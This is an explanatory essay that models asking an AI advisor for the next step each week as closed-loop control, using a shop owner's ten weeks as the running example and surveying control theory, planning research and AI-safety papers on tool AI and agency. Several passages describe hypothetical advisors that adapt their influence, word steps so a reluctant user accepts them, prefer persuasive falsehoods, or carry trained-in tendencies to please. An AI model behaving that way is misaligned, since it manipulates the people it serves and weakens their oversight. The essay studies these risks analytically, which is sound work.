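# Asking an AI "what should I do next?" as closed-loop control

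## What changes when you ask for the next step instead of a whole plan?

In next-step consultation, a person asks an AI system what to do, does it, reports what happened and asks what to do next, often many times over. The AI system only advises and takes no action in the world itself. Chatbots suit this because the conversation stays open and asking another question takes almost no effort.

Asking an AI for the next step after finishing each one creates a feedback loop. Control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a desired result, mostly deals with devices such as thermostats and cruise control, but its basic distinctions also apply when a language model chooses the steps and a person carries them out. They help separate two effects that people tend to confuse: the advice can take account of mistakes and surprises, and the person follows a course of action without ever having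 seen the whole of it.

### The shop owner's ten Fridays

Suppose a small shop's sales have been slipping. The owner gives herself ten weeks to turn them round, and she can consult an AI advisor.

She might ask once and get a *fixed plan*, a sequence of steps that nothing during the ten weeks will change. She marks down the slow stock in week one, moves the bestsellers to the window in week two, starts opening on Sundays in week three, and so on, whatever her sales are.

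Or she might ask once and get a *contingency plan*, which sets out in advance what to do for each possible result. For example, she would stay open on Sundays if the takings cover the extra wages, and otherwise close on Sundays again and try late opening on Thursdays. Such plans can be very short. A well-known one for ordering stock has two numbers, a reorder point and a target level. Whenever stock falls to the reorder point or below, the shop orders enough to bring it back up to the target. *Integrating ADI*, a paper on inventory control, proves that a rule of this form is optimal in its model when every order carries a set-up cost, provided that both numbers may vary with the demand already known.

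Or she can come back every Friday for ten weeks, type in the week's results, ask what to do next, and do it. This is next-step consultation. Her *report* is what she types, and it is the only information the advisor gets about the results.

### Open and closed loops

Following a printed route is *open-loop control*, in which actions do not depend on observations made along the way. "Left at the church" stays the fourth instruction even if the driver got the third one wrong. Turn-by-turn navigation is *closed-loop control*, also called feedback control, because each instruction depends on where the car is. Google (2009) used this contrast to promote its new app in *Announcing Google Maps Navigation for Android 2.0*. If you missed a turn while driving from a list of directions, the company wrote, "Forget it, you're on your own," but the app would reroute you automatically.

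The fixed plan is an open loop, like a printed route. The contingency plan and the Friday consultations are both closed loops, because what the owner does in week six depends on how weeks one to five went.

The usual reason for closing a loop, which LibreTexts' *Introduction* to feedback systems gives in a sentence, is that feedback can make a system less sensitive to outside disturbances and to changes in the system itself. Stock is an easy case. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* model it like this:

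next week's stock = this week's stock + the order − what customers buy

Suppose a shop owner plans to order 30 jars of honey every week, expecting to sell them all, but customers buy only 25. Five jars pile up each week, reaching 50 by the end of the tenth, and nothing in the plan corrects this. If she instead starts with an empty shelf and each week orders only enough to bring it back up to 30, she never has more than five left over. But according to the slides, open loop does as well as closed loop in a deterministic problem, one with no randomness. If the owner knew exactly what her customers would buy, she could write down all ten orders on day one and do just as well as if she decided each week.

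A control loop needs a part that measures, a part that decides and a part that acts. In the shop, the advisor is the controller, which decides what to do. The owner is both the sensor, because she reads the till and writes the report, and the actuator (the part that acts), because she moves the shelves and changes the prices. Unlike a thermometer or a boiler, she can be persuaded, and she may leave out an embarrassing number or carry out only half of an instruction she thinks is silly.

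(Some industrial writers use the words differently. An excerpt on a Taylor & Francis reference page keeps "closed-loop" for systems with no human operator, so that a worker who sees an error light and turns a valve belongs to an *open* loop. On that usage the shop would be open-loop by definition. In control theory the test is whether the actions depend on the observations, and it makes no difference whether a wire or a shopkeeper carries the signal.)

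### Reading the plan before anyone acts

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every history of actions and observations. MIT OpenCourseWare's slides give the example of a two-game chess match, in which "always play bold" is an open-loop policy and "play timid if and only if you are ahead" is a closed-loop one. Both are short enough for a player to memorize before the match. A contingency plan is a written closed-loop policy. Next-step consultation gives the owner one action at a time, and only for the history that happened.

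| Way of taking advice | Do the steps depend on results? | Can the owner read all of it before she acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | No | Yes |
| Contingency plan | Yes | Yes |
| Next-step consultation | Yes | No |

Only some of the differences between the fixed plan and the Friday consultations come from feedback, as the contingency plan shows. Imagine two owners with identical shops and an advisor that works from a single rule. One owner gets the whole rule in writing on day one. The other sends a report each Friday and gets back the step the rule prescribes for it. If the two shops have the same results and both owners do as the rule prescribes, they take the same ten steps and correct the same mistakes. The error correction therefore comes from the feedback, and the owner with the written rule gets all of that correction too.

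The Friday owner can't see in week one that three bad weeks in a row lead to a bank loan. The advisor also isn't bound to a rule, so it can choose its answer for week seven, and how to word it, based on how she responded to the first six. An advisor could write the same tactic into a contingency plan, but then the owner could read it: "if she hesitates over the loan, mention that her competitor has just taken one." Most people would question that line. The worries about influence and foresight therefore come from the owner seeing the policy only one step at a time, not from feedback itself.

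The main reason not to always ask for a contingency plan is its size. Researchers who design software for planning under uncertainty face the same choice, between what they call offline and online planning. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) surveys methods for problems in which the decision-maker sees only imperfect signs of the true state, as the advisor does with its Friday reports. An offline method works out the best action for every possible situation in advance, which produces what the survey calls "an exponentially large contingency plan". An online method looks a short way ahead from the current situation, picks an action, and plans again after the next observation. *DESPOT* (2016) presents an online method that chooses an action only for the current *belief*, which is the planner's estimate of how likely each state is.

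A full contingency plan gets large even for a shop. If sales each week can only be up, flat or down, there are 3 possible histories of reports after the first Friday, 9 after the second and 59,049 after the tenth. A plan with an entry for each of these histories, over all ten weeks, has 88,572 entries, of which the owner will use ten. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) puts the practical limit of offline planning at problems where the planner can reach perhaps hundreds or low thousands of different beliefs. Different histories can lead to the same belief, so the shop's real table would be smaller than 88,572 entries, and a good rule of thumb like the reorder rule shrinks it much further. But a real shop has more than three kinds of week, which would make the table larger.

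A contingency plan also covers only the results that its author thought of. If the council digs up the street in week five, the plan may have no entry for it, but the owner who asks for the next step can put it in her Friday report. Similarly, Ross and colleagues note that in software, a small change in how the environment behaves can force an offline method to recompute its whole policy, which may take hours or days, while some online methods need no extra computation. So the two owners correct mistakes equally well only as long as the written rule covers what happens to them. Beyond that, asking for the next step has a practical advantage over the contingency plan.

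### Tool AI, and the driver in the loop

The hope that an AI system will be safer if it only gives advice is older than chatbots. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that wanted to build "Friendly" AI agents. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected what he called "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the user to follow it, change it or ignore it.

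Karnofsky described a tool AI and an agent AI as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other options that scored well. He argued that neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect its summary to be deceptive.

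Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He mainly argued that showing somebody a plan is also an action, with effects on the person who sees it, and that a program has to select what to show. To explain a plan, the program would have to model the user, predict what the user will believe after each possible explanation, and pick the explanation with the highest score. If the score rewards good outcomes, a falsehood that gets the user to do the right thing scores higher than a truth that doesn't. If it rewards accurate predictions, a self-fulfilling prophecy scores very well. Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he admitted that he had not got far in saying precisely what people gain when a human has to approve a machine's suggestion.

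His argument barely applies to a route planner, because "turn left" leaves little room for choosing between explanations. It applies more to an advisor that writes free-form prose to one person every week for ten weeks and gets a reply each time.

In the comments under the reply, Karnofsky refined his proposal, suggesting that the program compute a whole policy and print it in readable form, with tools for asking what its effects would be. People would examine the printout and adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then would anyone carry it out. In the shop example, this would be a contingency plan inspected before opening day. Yudkowsky objected that the design they were using as an example, a mathematical idealisation called AIXI, might represent the world in terms no human could recognise, leaving nothing readable to print. He thought that even with other designs, it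 would be hard to translate plans for people without reasoning about how people would take them. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software developers overcome this sort of obstacle all the time by building good interfaces. Yudkowsky replied that people cannot understand most AI algorithms, and cited the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest for film-recommendation software, by blending 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its builders did have good interfaces for seeing why it made its recommendations, and noted that he and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how often software can be made comprehensible. Either way, they were arguing about whether a person could understand a complete policy laid out in advance, which next-step consultation doesn't produce.

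Karnofsky's own example was already giving turn-by-turn directions when his critique appeared. Google's *Crossing the 50 billion km mark* (2012), published some six weeks earlier, announced that the company's Android app had provided 50 billion kilometres of them, and Karnofsky himself mentions sending a route to his phone's navigation application. A navigation app that reroutes after each wrong turn calculates and displays, as a tool should, and leaves the steering to the driver. Yet the driver acts on the display and the app calculates again from the car's new position, so the loop closes through the driver.

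This matters for Karnofsky's definition, in which the tool takes its existing data as fixed. That is true of each answer on its own, but not of a series, because earlier answers affect later data. The car's position at noon depends partly on the instruction given at 11:55, and the shop owner's report this Friday depends partly on the advice she got last Friday. Her loop relies on a human even more than the driver's does, because the phone finds the car's position by itself, while only the owner reads the till. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay against the tool proposal, calls drivers "appendages" of the app and argues that the more users trust a tool, the less they will check its answers before acting on them. Whether this makes the loop an agent is a separate question.

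Three questions remain open about how the shop owner's Friday consultations compare with a plan given once. The first is how much better they correct errors, when her customers, her suppliers and the advisor's own guesses will all sometimes surprise her. The second is how far the advisor can practise *adaptive influence*, which means adjusting its influence on her to how she has responded so far. The third is whether she can tell in week four where the steps will have taken her by week ten, which researchers have also asked about drivers who follow directions from a phone. The fixed plan is the natural baseline for error correction. For influence and foresight, the contingency plan is the fairer comparison, because it also has feedback and she could have read it on day one.

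## Whose policy is being carried out?

By the tenth Friday the shop owner has taken ten steps. The policy behind them also determines what she would have done if the weeks had gone differently, so a list of the steps doesn't fully describe it. Writing down what she and the AI each contribute helps to identify the policy and show how much of it is hers.

### Two rules joined into one

Each Friday the advisor uses a rule, A, to turn the reports it has received and its own earlier messages into a new message. The owner uses her own rule, P, to turn that message and everything she has seen for herself into an action in the shop.

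message = A(reports and messages so far)

action = P(everything she has seen so far, message)

Substituting the first line into the second gives

action = P(everything she has seen so far, A(reports and messages so far))

"Everything she has seen" includes the reports and the messages, so the action now depends only on the history, and the joined rule is a policy. Nobody wrote it down, and neither side knows all of it. (Language models usually pick their words partly at random. In that case the policy gives a probability for each action instead of a single action.)

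*Compliance* is the share of advised steps that the owner carries out as advised. If it is 100%, P passes the message through unchanged, and the policy reduces to A. The shop then follows the advisor's policy, although the owner performs every action.

Even then she has some say. She writes the reports, so if a burst pipe closed the shop for two days and she mentions only the low takings, the advisor will respond as it would to a bad week for sales. Some advice also leaves most of the choosing to her. If the advisor says "make the window more inviting" rather than "raise the price of honey by 50 pence", she still has to decide what to change.

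A also covers Friday reports the owner never made. She could open a new chat, type in different figures and read what the advisor would have told her. This matters because a series of answers amounts to a closed-loop policy only if different reports would have produced different answers. If she had instead opened one fortune cookie a week and obeyed it, she would have been following a fixed plan one line at a time, because the slips inside would have been the same whatever her takings.

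That policy is far larger than the contingency plan for three kinds of week. If the advisor can distinguish five kinds of report (takings sharply down, slightly down, flat, slightly up or sharply up), ten Fridays allow 5^10 = 9,765,625 different histories, and the owner lives through one of them. A contains 12,207,030 answers across all ten Fridays, and she reads ten of them.

Any rule that agrees with A on those ten would have given her the same ten weeks. Even if each choice is between only two steps, the number of such rules has more than 3.6 million digits. A good advisor presumably gives similar answers to similar reports, which greatly reduces that number. But ten successful weeks are poor evidence of what the advisor would have recommended after a terrible start.

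### When she follows only some of the advice

Most people will follow some advice and ignore the rest. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, model a person with fixed habits, meaning a set probability of each action in each situation. A machine may recommend an action. The person takes it with probability θ, the "adherence level", which can vary with the situation and the advice. Otherwise the person falls back on habit, leaving out the recommended action:

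chance of the recommended action = θ

chance of any other action = (1 − θ) × usual chance of that action ÷ (1 − usual chance of the recommended action)

Suppose that after a flat week the owner, without advice, would cut prices 60% of the time, stay open late 30% of the time and change nothing 10% of the time. The advisor recommends staying open late, and she now does so 70% of the time (θ = 0.7). The other 30% keeps its original six-to-one split, so she cuts prices about 26% of the time and changes nothing about 4% of the time. The shop's policy is therefore a mixture of the advisor's rule and her habits.

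High compliance can mean that the advisor is in control or just that the advisor and the owner agree, so θ is not the advisor's share of the decisions. The owner would have stayed open late 30% of the time anyway, so the advice added 40 percentage points. If she had already been inclined to do so 65% of the time, the advice would have added only five points at the same θ.

The formula also behaves oddly when θ is zero, because the owner then does anything except what the advisor recommended, instead of going back to her own policy. An advisor that knew this could stop her from cutting prices by recommending price cuts. In the model, she follows her own habits unchanged only when the machine chooses to "defer", which means giving no advice. One version subtracts a fixed penalty for each piece of advice, and the best policy is then to advise only where it improves on leaving the person alone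 until the end by at least that penalty. Next-step consultation has no built-in option to defer, because the owner asks every Friday and gets an answer.

To work out the best advice, Chen and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment. The machine's action is the advice, and the chance of reaching a new situation is a sum over everything the person might do in response. In the shop, the owner's habits would enter this calculation in the same place as her customers' tastes, so the best message depends on what she is likely to do with it. Earlier work by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, which the paper cites, found that when people often don't follow advice, the best advice can differ from the best action. If closing on Mondays would save the most money but the owner would never agree to it, the advisor may do better to recommend shorter hours. A now includes a model of P, and an observer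 can't cleanly separate the owner's part of the policy from the advisor's.

The paper also proves that if adherence rises everywhere, the best result the machine can achieve never gets worse. This holds for the best possible advice, but an owner with a bad advisor can easily do worse by complying more. A machine maximising the reward in this model would therefore lose nothing if the person became more obedient, but it has no way to make her so, because the model assumes that habits and adherence levels stay fixed. A real owner who lost money on last week's advice will probably be warier this week, so her θ should depend on the whole history and not just on the current state of the shop. Experiments are needed to measure how often real people comply.

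### Three views of the advisor

Researchers disagree about when a system that only answers questions counts as an agent. If the shop follows the advisor's policy, that may be a reason to call the advisor one.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system called Scientist AI, which forms theories about the world and estimates probabilities. On their account, an agent needs intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their design greatly limits the system's ability to act and aims to remove its goals. But they warn that a user could turn it into an agent, "intentionally or inadvertently", by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carrying out the answers. Adding new observations to each question could also give the system a sense of its own situation. They have in mind software that carries out the answers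 automatically, whereas the shop owner carries them out by hand.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go further in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. They accept that high intelligence and agency are separable in theory, but hold that a question-answering machine that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent. Its actions are pieces of text, and it has less control and bandwidth than an agent that acts directly. The shop is a persistent world in this sense, because each Friday's question comes from a shop that earlier answers have changed. They add that even a system that aims only to minimise its future prediction errors has an incentive to make the future more predictable and to manipulate users into asking questions with predictable answers. In the shop, such an advisor might favour dull steps because their results are easy to forecast.

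Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a predictor need not be an agent if its makers train it on a fixed set of data and nothing in the training rewards it for what happens after it answers. Such a predictor can forecast the effects of its answers but has no stake in them. Any agency in the system then lies in the "scaffolding", the program around the predictor that decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. A guardrail constrains this program.

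They illustrate this with a marker that moves one place left or right along a number line at every step. The predictor announces the probability of a move to the right, and any figure it announces between a quarter and three quarters becomes the actual probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor with a goal could choose whichever one served it. To bring the marker to +5, it would announce a high probability whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and a low one whenever it was to the right.

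A predictor that meets the paper's symmetry condition can't steer to +5. Doing so requires a push to the right at both +3 and −3, but under the condition any push to the right at +3 must come with an equal push to the left at −3. The condition does allow steering towards zero, which is symmetrical. The strength of the protection also depends on how many such symmetries the situation has, which the paper doesn't analyse. Good and bad weeks in a shop aren't mirror images in any obvious way, so it is unclear how much this result would protect the owner.

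These views conflict less than they seem to. Bengio and colleagues state in their 2026 paper that their guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agentic system, which is what the 2025 paper warned about. The loop can have a goal even if the predictor inside it has none. Genewein and colleagues differ from Bengio and colleagues partly in terminology, because they call anything that keeps acting on a lasting world an agent, even if it acts through text. They also differ in substance, because they consider a system that aims to reduce its *future* errors, while the disinterested predictor only has to fit existing data. Bengio and colleagues agree that if developers checked the predictor's forecasts after release and kept the versions that scored best, this would create pressure to steer the world.

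A lot depends on how the advisor was trained, which puts the shop owner in a weak position. The disinterested predictor is still a proposal, and the paper describing it acknowledges that its formal requirement is hard to check from a system's outward behaviour. The shop owner is using a chatbot, and developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. The same paper identifies such training as a source of goals that nobody specified.

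### Would it choose differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't rely on anyone's description of the system. A system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of an icy track with three squares, usually with cheese in the right-hand square. The ice sometimes makes the mouse slip the wrong way. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose, the mouse will start choosing differently once it has had a chance to learn about the change. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it would lie just the same in a wider pipe.

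A closed loop alone doesn't make a system an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, which asks whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. If a heater is rewired to cool the room, the thermostat will keep turning it on as the room gets colder. A shop's contingency plan with the line "if takings fall, cut prices further" could fail in the same way. Suppose customers start to take low prices as a sign of stale goods, so that every cut now reduces sales. The plan would prescribe one cut after another. Kenton and colleagues would count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the heater. They would count the plan together with its author as an agent for the same reason.

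If its developers don't retrain it during the ten weeks, the advisor on its own resembles what the paper calls a frozen policy, which generally fails the test unless one includes the training process. Yet the owner can tell a chatbot in one sentence that price cuts now put customers off, and it will probably stop recommending them. The paper classes humans as agents for much the same reason, since it is easy to explain to a person in ordinary language that their actions now have different consequences. A chatbot thus falls somewhere between the thermostat and the person.

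It is hard to be more definite, because the test relies on an unclear line between the rules by which the world and the system work, which the paper calls mechanisms, and the events those rules produce. When the advisor reads that price cuts have stopped working, it is unclear whether its policy has changed or the same policy has received a new report. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues leave undefined what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two versions. They also say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

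The test reveals more if the owner's behavior changes instead of the customers', because the advisor affects the shop only through her. If she started doing the opposite of whatever she read, an advisor that merely states the best step would keep stating it, while one that is steering her would start recommending the opposite of what it is trying to bring about.

Kenton and colleagues find this kind of dependence in a recommender system that picks content by predicted clicks. If its developers based the predictions on past user data, a change in how people's opinions react to the content would change what the system recommends. They say this can be read as the system influencing people in a goal-directed way. The system is adapting to how people respond to it, whether or not anyone intended it to.

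The owner passes the test easily if she is watching her customers. If they turn against low prices and she notices, she will stop cutting prices, whatever the advisor recommends. But suppose she has got used to following the advisor and would go on cutting prices until it recommended stopping. She is still an agent in choosing her advisor, since she would drop it if the shop did badly enough, but she has become more like a tool in setting prices. The paper allows for this, noting that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others".

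The owner and advisor together pass the test most clearly. When price cuts stop working, takings fall, the owner reports the drop, the advisor recommends something else, and the owner does it. This can happen even if she follows every instruction blindly and the advisor never sees a customer.

*Discovering Agents* describes a similar arrangement, the actor-critic system, which is common in machine learning. One component, the critic, estimates the reward of each available action, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic's objective is to be accurate, and the actor's is to follow the critic. If the world starts to work differently, the critic's rule changes in response, while the actor's changes only because the critic's has. The test identifies two agents in a detailed diagram of this system, but only one, whose objective is the reward, in a diagram with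 fewer variables.

The paper also discusses an easy mistake, treating the critic as the only agent and leaving out the actor. An analyst who drew the diagram that way would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the world. It is just as easy to say that the shop's advisor only tries to give correct answers and the owner only follows its suggestions. That description omits the fact that the two of them have been trying to change the shop's sales for ten weeks.

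This is good evidence that the owner and the advisor together act as an agent with respect to the shop's takings, but it doesn't show that they have merged into a single agent. When a human and a robot share an objective, the paper's algorithm assigns all their decisions to the same agent, which the authors consider an error and hope to fix.

### Where the goal is kept

If the pair has a goal, something must retain it from one Friday to the next. Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that goal-directedness requires a persistent state, and they design Scientist AI to start fresh with every question. Suppose the owner's advisor works this way too. Every Friday the owner opens a new chat, types that she wants to turn sales round by week ten, and enters all the results so far.

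The goal is now in her head, or in the note she pastes into the chat, and it lasts from week to week as well as it would in the advisor's memory. The same paper acknowledges that a plain language model can act toward a goal if somebody includes the goal in its input at every turn. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), which classifies systems that answer a caller's queries, likewise describes systems that pursue "a goal carried by the query". So the loop still works without the advisor's memory, as long as the owner supplies what the advisor has forgotten.

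A business owner who asks an AI what to do next each week has to restate her goal each time, which gives her a chance to change it. She may also change it by accident. In week one she might ask how to get back to a profit without borrowing, and in week six only how to increase sales. The second question no longer rules out a bank loan, and she may not notice that she has dropped that condition.

The owner can't edit every goal that might be at work, though. If training has given the advisor a tendency to please, say, or to recommend whatever keeps people asking, that tendency is stored in the model's *weights*, the numbers its developers set during training. The same weights produce the answer in every new chat, so the tendency persists from one Friday to the next even if the advisor has no memory of earlier chats.

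Long-term scheming is harder for a system without memory, since it would have to infer from each question what it had been doing before. The 2025 paper considers this danger even for its own design, in which a hidden agent might infer its situation from clues in the question. An owner who pastes in nine weeks of past advice gives the system many such clues.

### "But she can always say no"

One could object that talk of the advisor's policy is exaggerated, because the owner is an adult with her own shop. Nothing the advisor suggests happens unless she does it, and she can close the chat whenever she likes.

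She can reject A's recommendations, and this power affects the joined policy even in weeks when she doesn't use it, because a policy also covers histories that never occur. If she would refuse to burn down the shop for the insurance money, then the joined policy contains no arson, even if A would recommend it after several disastrous weeks. An owner who has followed all ten steps may still be ready to reject thousands of others.

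But who controls the shop depends on what P actually returns, both at the histories that occur and at those that might have. The power to refuse means only that P *could* return something other than the message. An owner who would accept any sensible-sounding step has the same power to refuse as one who checks every step against her books, but the first owner's shop follows the advisor's rule almost entirely. The power is also harder to use well on a series of steps than on a written plan, because the owner can refuse the loan in week seven but had no chance in week one to refuse the rule behind it.

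The owner's likely refusal can affect the advice before she hears it. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a human may override, and note that the system will generally do worse if it ignores how the human overrides them. An advisor that maximises takings would likewise account for the owner's refusals. It might drop a step that she would reject, as the objector hopes, or it might keep the step and word it so that she accepts it.

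How much control the owner and the advisor each have depends on what would change if one were replaced and the other kept. If another equally obedient owner, sending the same reports, would have taken the same ten steps, but another advisor would have led to ten different ones, then the advisor controlled what happened. If the owner would have taken the same steps under any advisor, then she controlled what happened, even if she did everything the advisor said.

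This question is about causes, which are separate from responsibility. A director who signs whatever accounts his bookkeeper prepares is responsible for them, although the bookkeeper chose every figure. Similarly, it may be fair for the bank to hold the shop owner to a loan she signed for on the advisor's recommendation, since she could have said no. But she can be responsible for the loan whether or not she would have taken it with a different advisor, and the company that trained her advisor may also be responsible. How much blame she deserves also depends on what she could have foreseen, given that each Friday she had read only the steps up to that day.

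## How much better does feedback correct errors than a plan made in advance?

The shop owner's gain from her Friday reports depends mostly on how often something unexpected happens at the shop. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the gain, but it assumes that the advisor knows what to do with a report. Experiments with language models suggest how well that assumption holds.

### Ten weeks of surprises

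Let x(t) be the distance between the shop's takings in week t and the owner's target, in hundreds of pounds. It changes like this:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here u(t) is the effect of the step she takes, and w(t) is an unpredictable shock, such as a new bus stop outside or a loyalty card at the shop across the road. The shocks are independent of each other, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the size of a typical shock and is also 1, which represents £100 here. The effect of a shock lasts until she responds, so customers who leave for the rival shop stay there until then.

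Suppose takings start on target. With a fixed plan, the owner chooses all ten values of u on the first day. Since she has no idea which way the shocks will go, she can do no better than set them to zero, and after ten weeks she is off target by the sum of the shocks:

x(10) = w(0) + w(1) + … + w(9)

The variances of independent shocks add, so the total variance is 10 and the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. She typically misses by about £320.

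Now suppose she reports the exact gap every Friday and the advisor recommends a step that closes it, so that u(t) = −x(t). Then x(t+1) = w(t), because the step cancels the whole reported gap and leaves only the new shock. The variance after ten weeks is 1, and she typically misses by £100. She can't eliminate this error, because the final shock arrives after the final report.

The gain is larger if gaps grow by themselves. In some shops a bad week leads to a worse one, for example because the owner can't afford to restock and the half-empty shelves put people off. If a gap grows by a factor of 1.2 a week, the first week's shock is more than five times its original size by the end. The variance under the fixed plan is then

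1 + 1.2² + 1.2⁴ + … + 1.2¹⁸ ≈ 84.9

and its square root is about 9.2. Full correction still leaves 1. In other shops the customers try the rival for a while and drift back, so gaps shrink without any help.

| What a gap does by itself each week | Typical miss after ten weeks, fixed plan | Typical miss, full correction every Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks to 0.8 of its size | £170 | £100 |
| Stays the same | £320 | £100 |
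| Grows to 1.2 times its size | £920 | £100 |

If there are no shocks and the model of the shop is correct, feedback does no better than a plan made in advance. If the model is wrong, feedback helps more than it does against random shocks of the same size. This happened with the honey orders, where the owner overestimated her sales by the same five jars every week. Ten random shocks partly cancel out and add up to only 3.2 typical ones, while the same mistake made ten times adds up to ten.

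The rule in this model, "close whatever gap you see", is simple enough to write down in advance, so a contingency plan would work as well here as asking the AI every Friday.

### Corrections that make things worse

Full correction works this well only if the advisor knows how strong its steps are. Suppose every step has twice the effect the advisor expects. A shop that is £100 short ends up £100 over, then £100 short again, and the effect of each new shock swings back and forth in the same way. The equation becomes x(t+1) = −x(t) + w(t), which gives a variance of 10 after ten weeks, the same as the fixed plan. If the steps are any stronger, the owner would have done better to leave the shop alone.

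Delays also reduce the benefit of feedback. If a step takes three extra weeks to work, four shocks arrive before it takes effect, and even perfect corrections leave a variance of 4, or a typical miss of £200. To keep misses that small, the advisor has to account for steps that haven't taken effect yet. If it ignores that last week's leaflets haven't reached anyone yet, it will recommend more leaflets to close the same gap.

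### What a report is worth in bits

In the model, reports are exact, but the owner may say only that takings were "slightly down". Information theory gives a limit on how much a report this vague can help.

It measures uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and four equally likely outcomes have two bits. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved this bound:

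entropy removed with feedback ≤ the most that open-loop control can remove + the controller's information about the state

Each bit of information therefore gives at most one bit of extra certainty about the outcome. The paper's example is a switch with two positions that the controller can flip or leave alone. A shop door sign works the same way. If OPEN and CLOSED are equally likely to be facing the street, and the owner turns the sign over or leaves it in the dark, the chances stay even. Looking at the sign gives her one bit, and she can then make sure it says OPEN. She wouldn't need to look if she could hang up a new sign with OPEN on both sides, and the first term on the right of the bound covers actions of this kind.

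The proof in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), rests on a simple observation. Once a controller has read a report, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller that started out with less uncertainty. From there it can remove no more entropy than open-loop control could. It can only be ahead by the amount of uncertainty that the report removed, which is the definition of the information in the report. (The open-loop term has to be the maximum over all starting situations, because some actions work better once the report has narrowed things down.)

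If the advisor can distinguish five kinds of report, a report carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and it carries that much only if all five are equally likely. Touchette and Lloyd work through an example with a coarse sensor, adapted here to a shop. Suppose takings are equally likely to be anywhere from £250 below target to £250 above it, and each kind of report covers a band £100 wide. The advisor recommends whatever would move the middle of the reported band onto the target. Afterwards takings are at most £50 off in either direction, so the range has shrunk from £500 to £100, a factor of five. This is a reduction of 2.3 bits, the most the bound allows. The next shock then adds new uncertainty.

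*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) turns the bound into a limit on how much feedback can shrink the gap. If the gap follows a bell curve, feedback can't bring its expected square below the best open-loop value times e^(−2I), where I is the information in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them). Each bit can therefore at best halve the typical gap.

Only information that affects the action counts toward the bound. Ten pages of sales figures add nothing if the advisor would have recommended the same step without them, as with the fortune cookies.

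The 2.3 bits can't simply be multiplied by ten Fridays, because the theorem covers a single step. Bania calls its extension to several steps "very weak", because it leaves out how earlier measurements bear on the current action. For control that goes on indefinitely, *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) shows that to hold a system steady, a controller must take in information at least as fast as the system would gain entropy if left alone. In the shop where gaps grow by a factor of 1.2 each week, growth alone adds log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26 bits a week. The shocks add more, especially if the owner wants to stay very close to the target. Five kinds of report can carry much more than 0.26 bits, so a rough report may well be enough to keep the gap from growing week after week, though not to hit the target every week.

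### Planning again every Friday

A real advisor has to work out its steps from something more complicated than one equation. One common method is a form of online planning. Every Friday the advisor draws up the best fixed plan for the remaining weeks, recommends the first step and discards the rest. Control engineers call this *open-loop feedback* control, because each plan is open-loop but the series of first steps responds to feedback.

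Replanning gives the best possible result in the model at the start of this section, and whenever the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the cost is quadratic. In other cases it can miss a better choice. Bania shows this with a small example, adapted below to a shop.

Takings are £100 short with two weeks left, and this time there are no shocks. The owner knows that moving her prices by one notch will change takings by £100, but she doesn't know in which direction. Higher prices might raise takings by bringing in more per sale or lower them by driving customers away, and she thinks the two are equally likely.

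An advisor that replans looks for the best fixed plan for the two weeks. Any overall change in prices is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. Since the penalty is the square of the gap, widening the gap raises the penalty more than narrowing it by the same amount lowers it, so the advisor recommends leaving prices alone. By the second Friday it has learnt nothing, so it recommends the same again, and the shop ends £100 short.

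A better advisor would tell her to raise prices by half a notch in the first week to see whether takings rise or fall. If they rise, they are £50 short, and raising prices by another half notch closes the gap. If they fall, they are £150 short, and cutting prices by one and a half notches closes it.

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed this idea in the 1960s under the name *dual control*. In dual control, an action both moves the system and reveals something about it that later actions can use. These two aims can conflict. After the first week of the price test, the average squared gap has risen from 1 to 1.25, so an advisor that optimized only for next Friday would never suggest the test.

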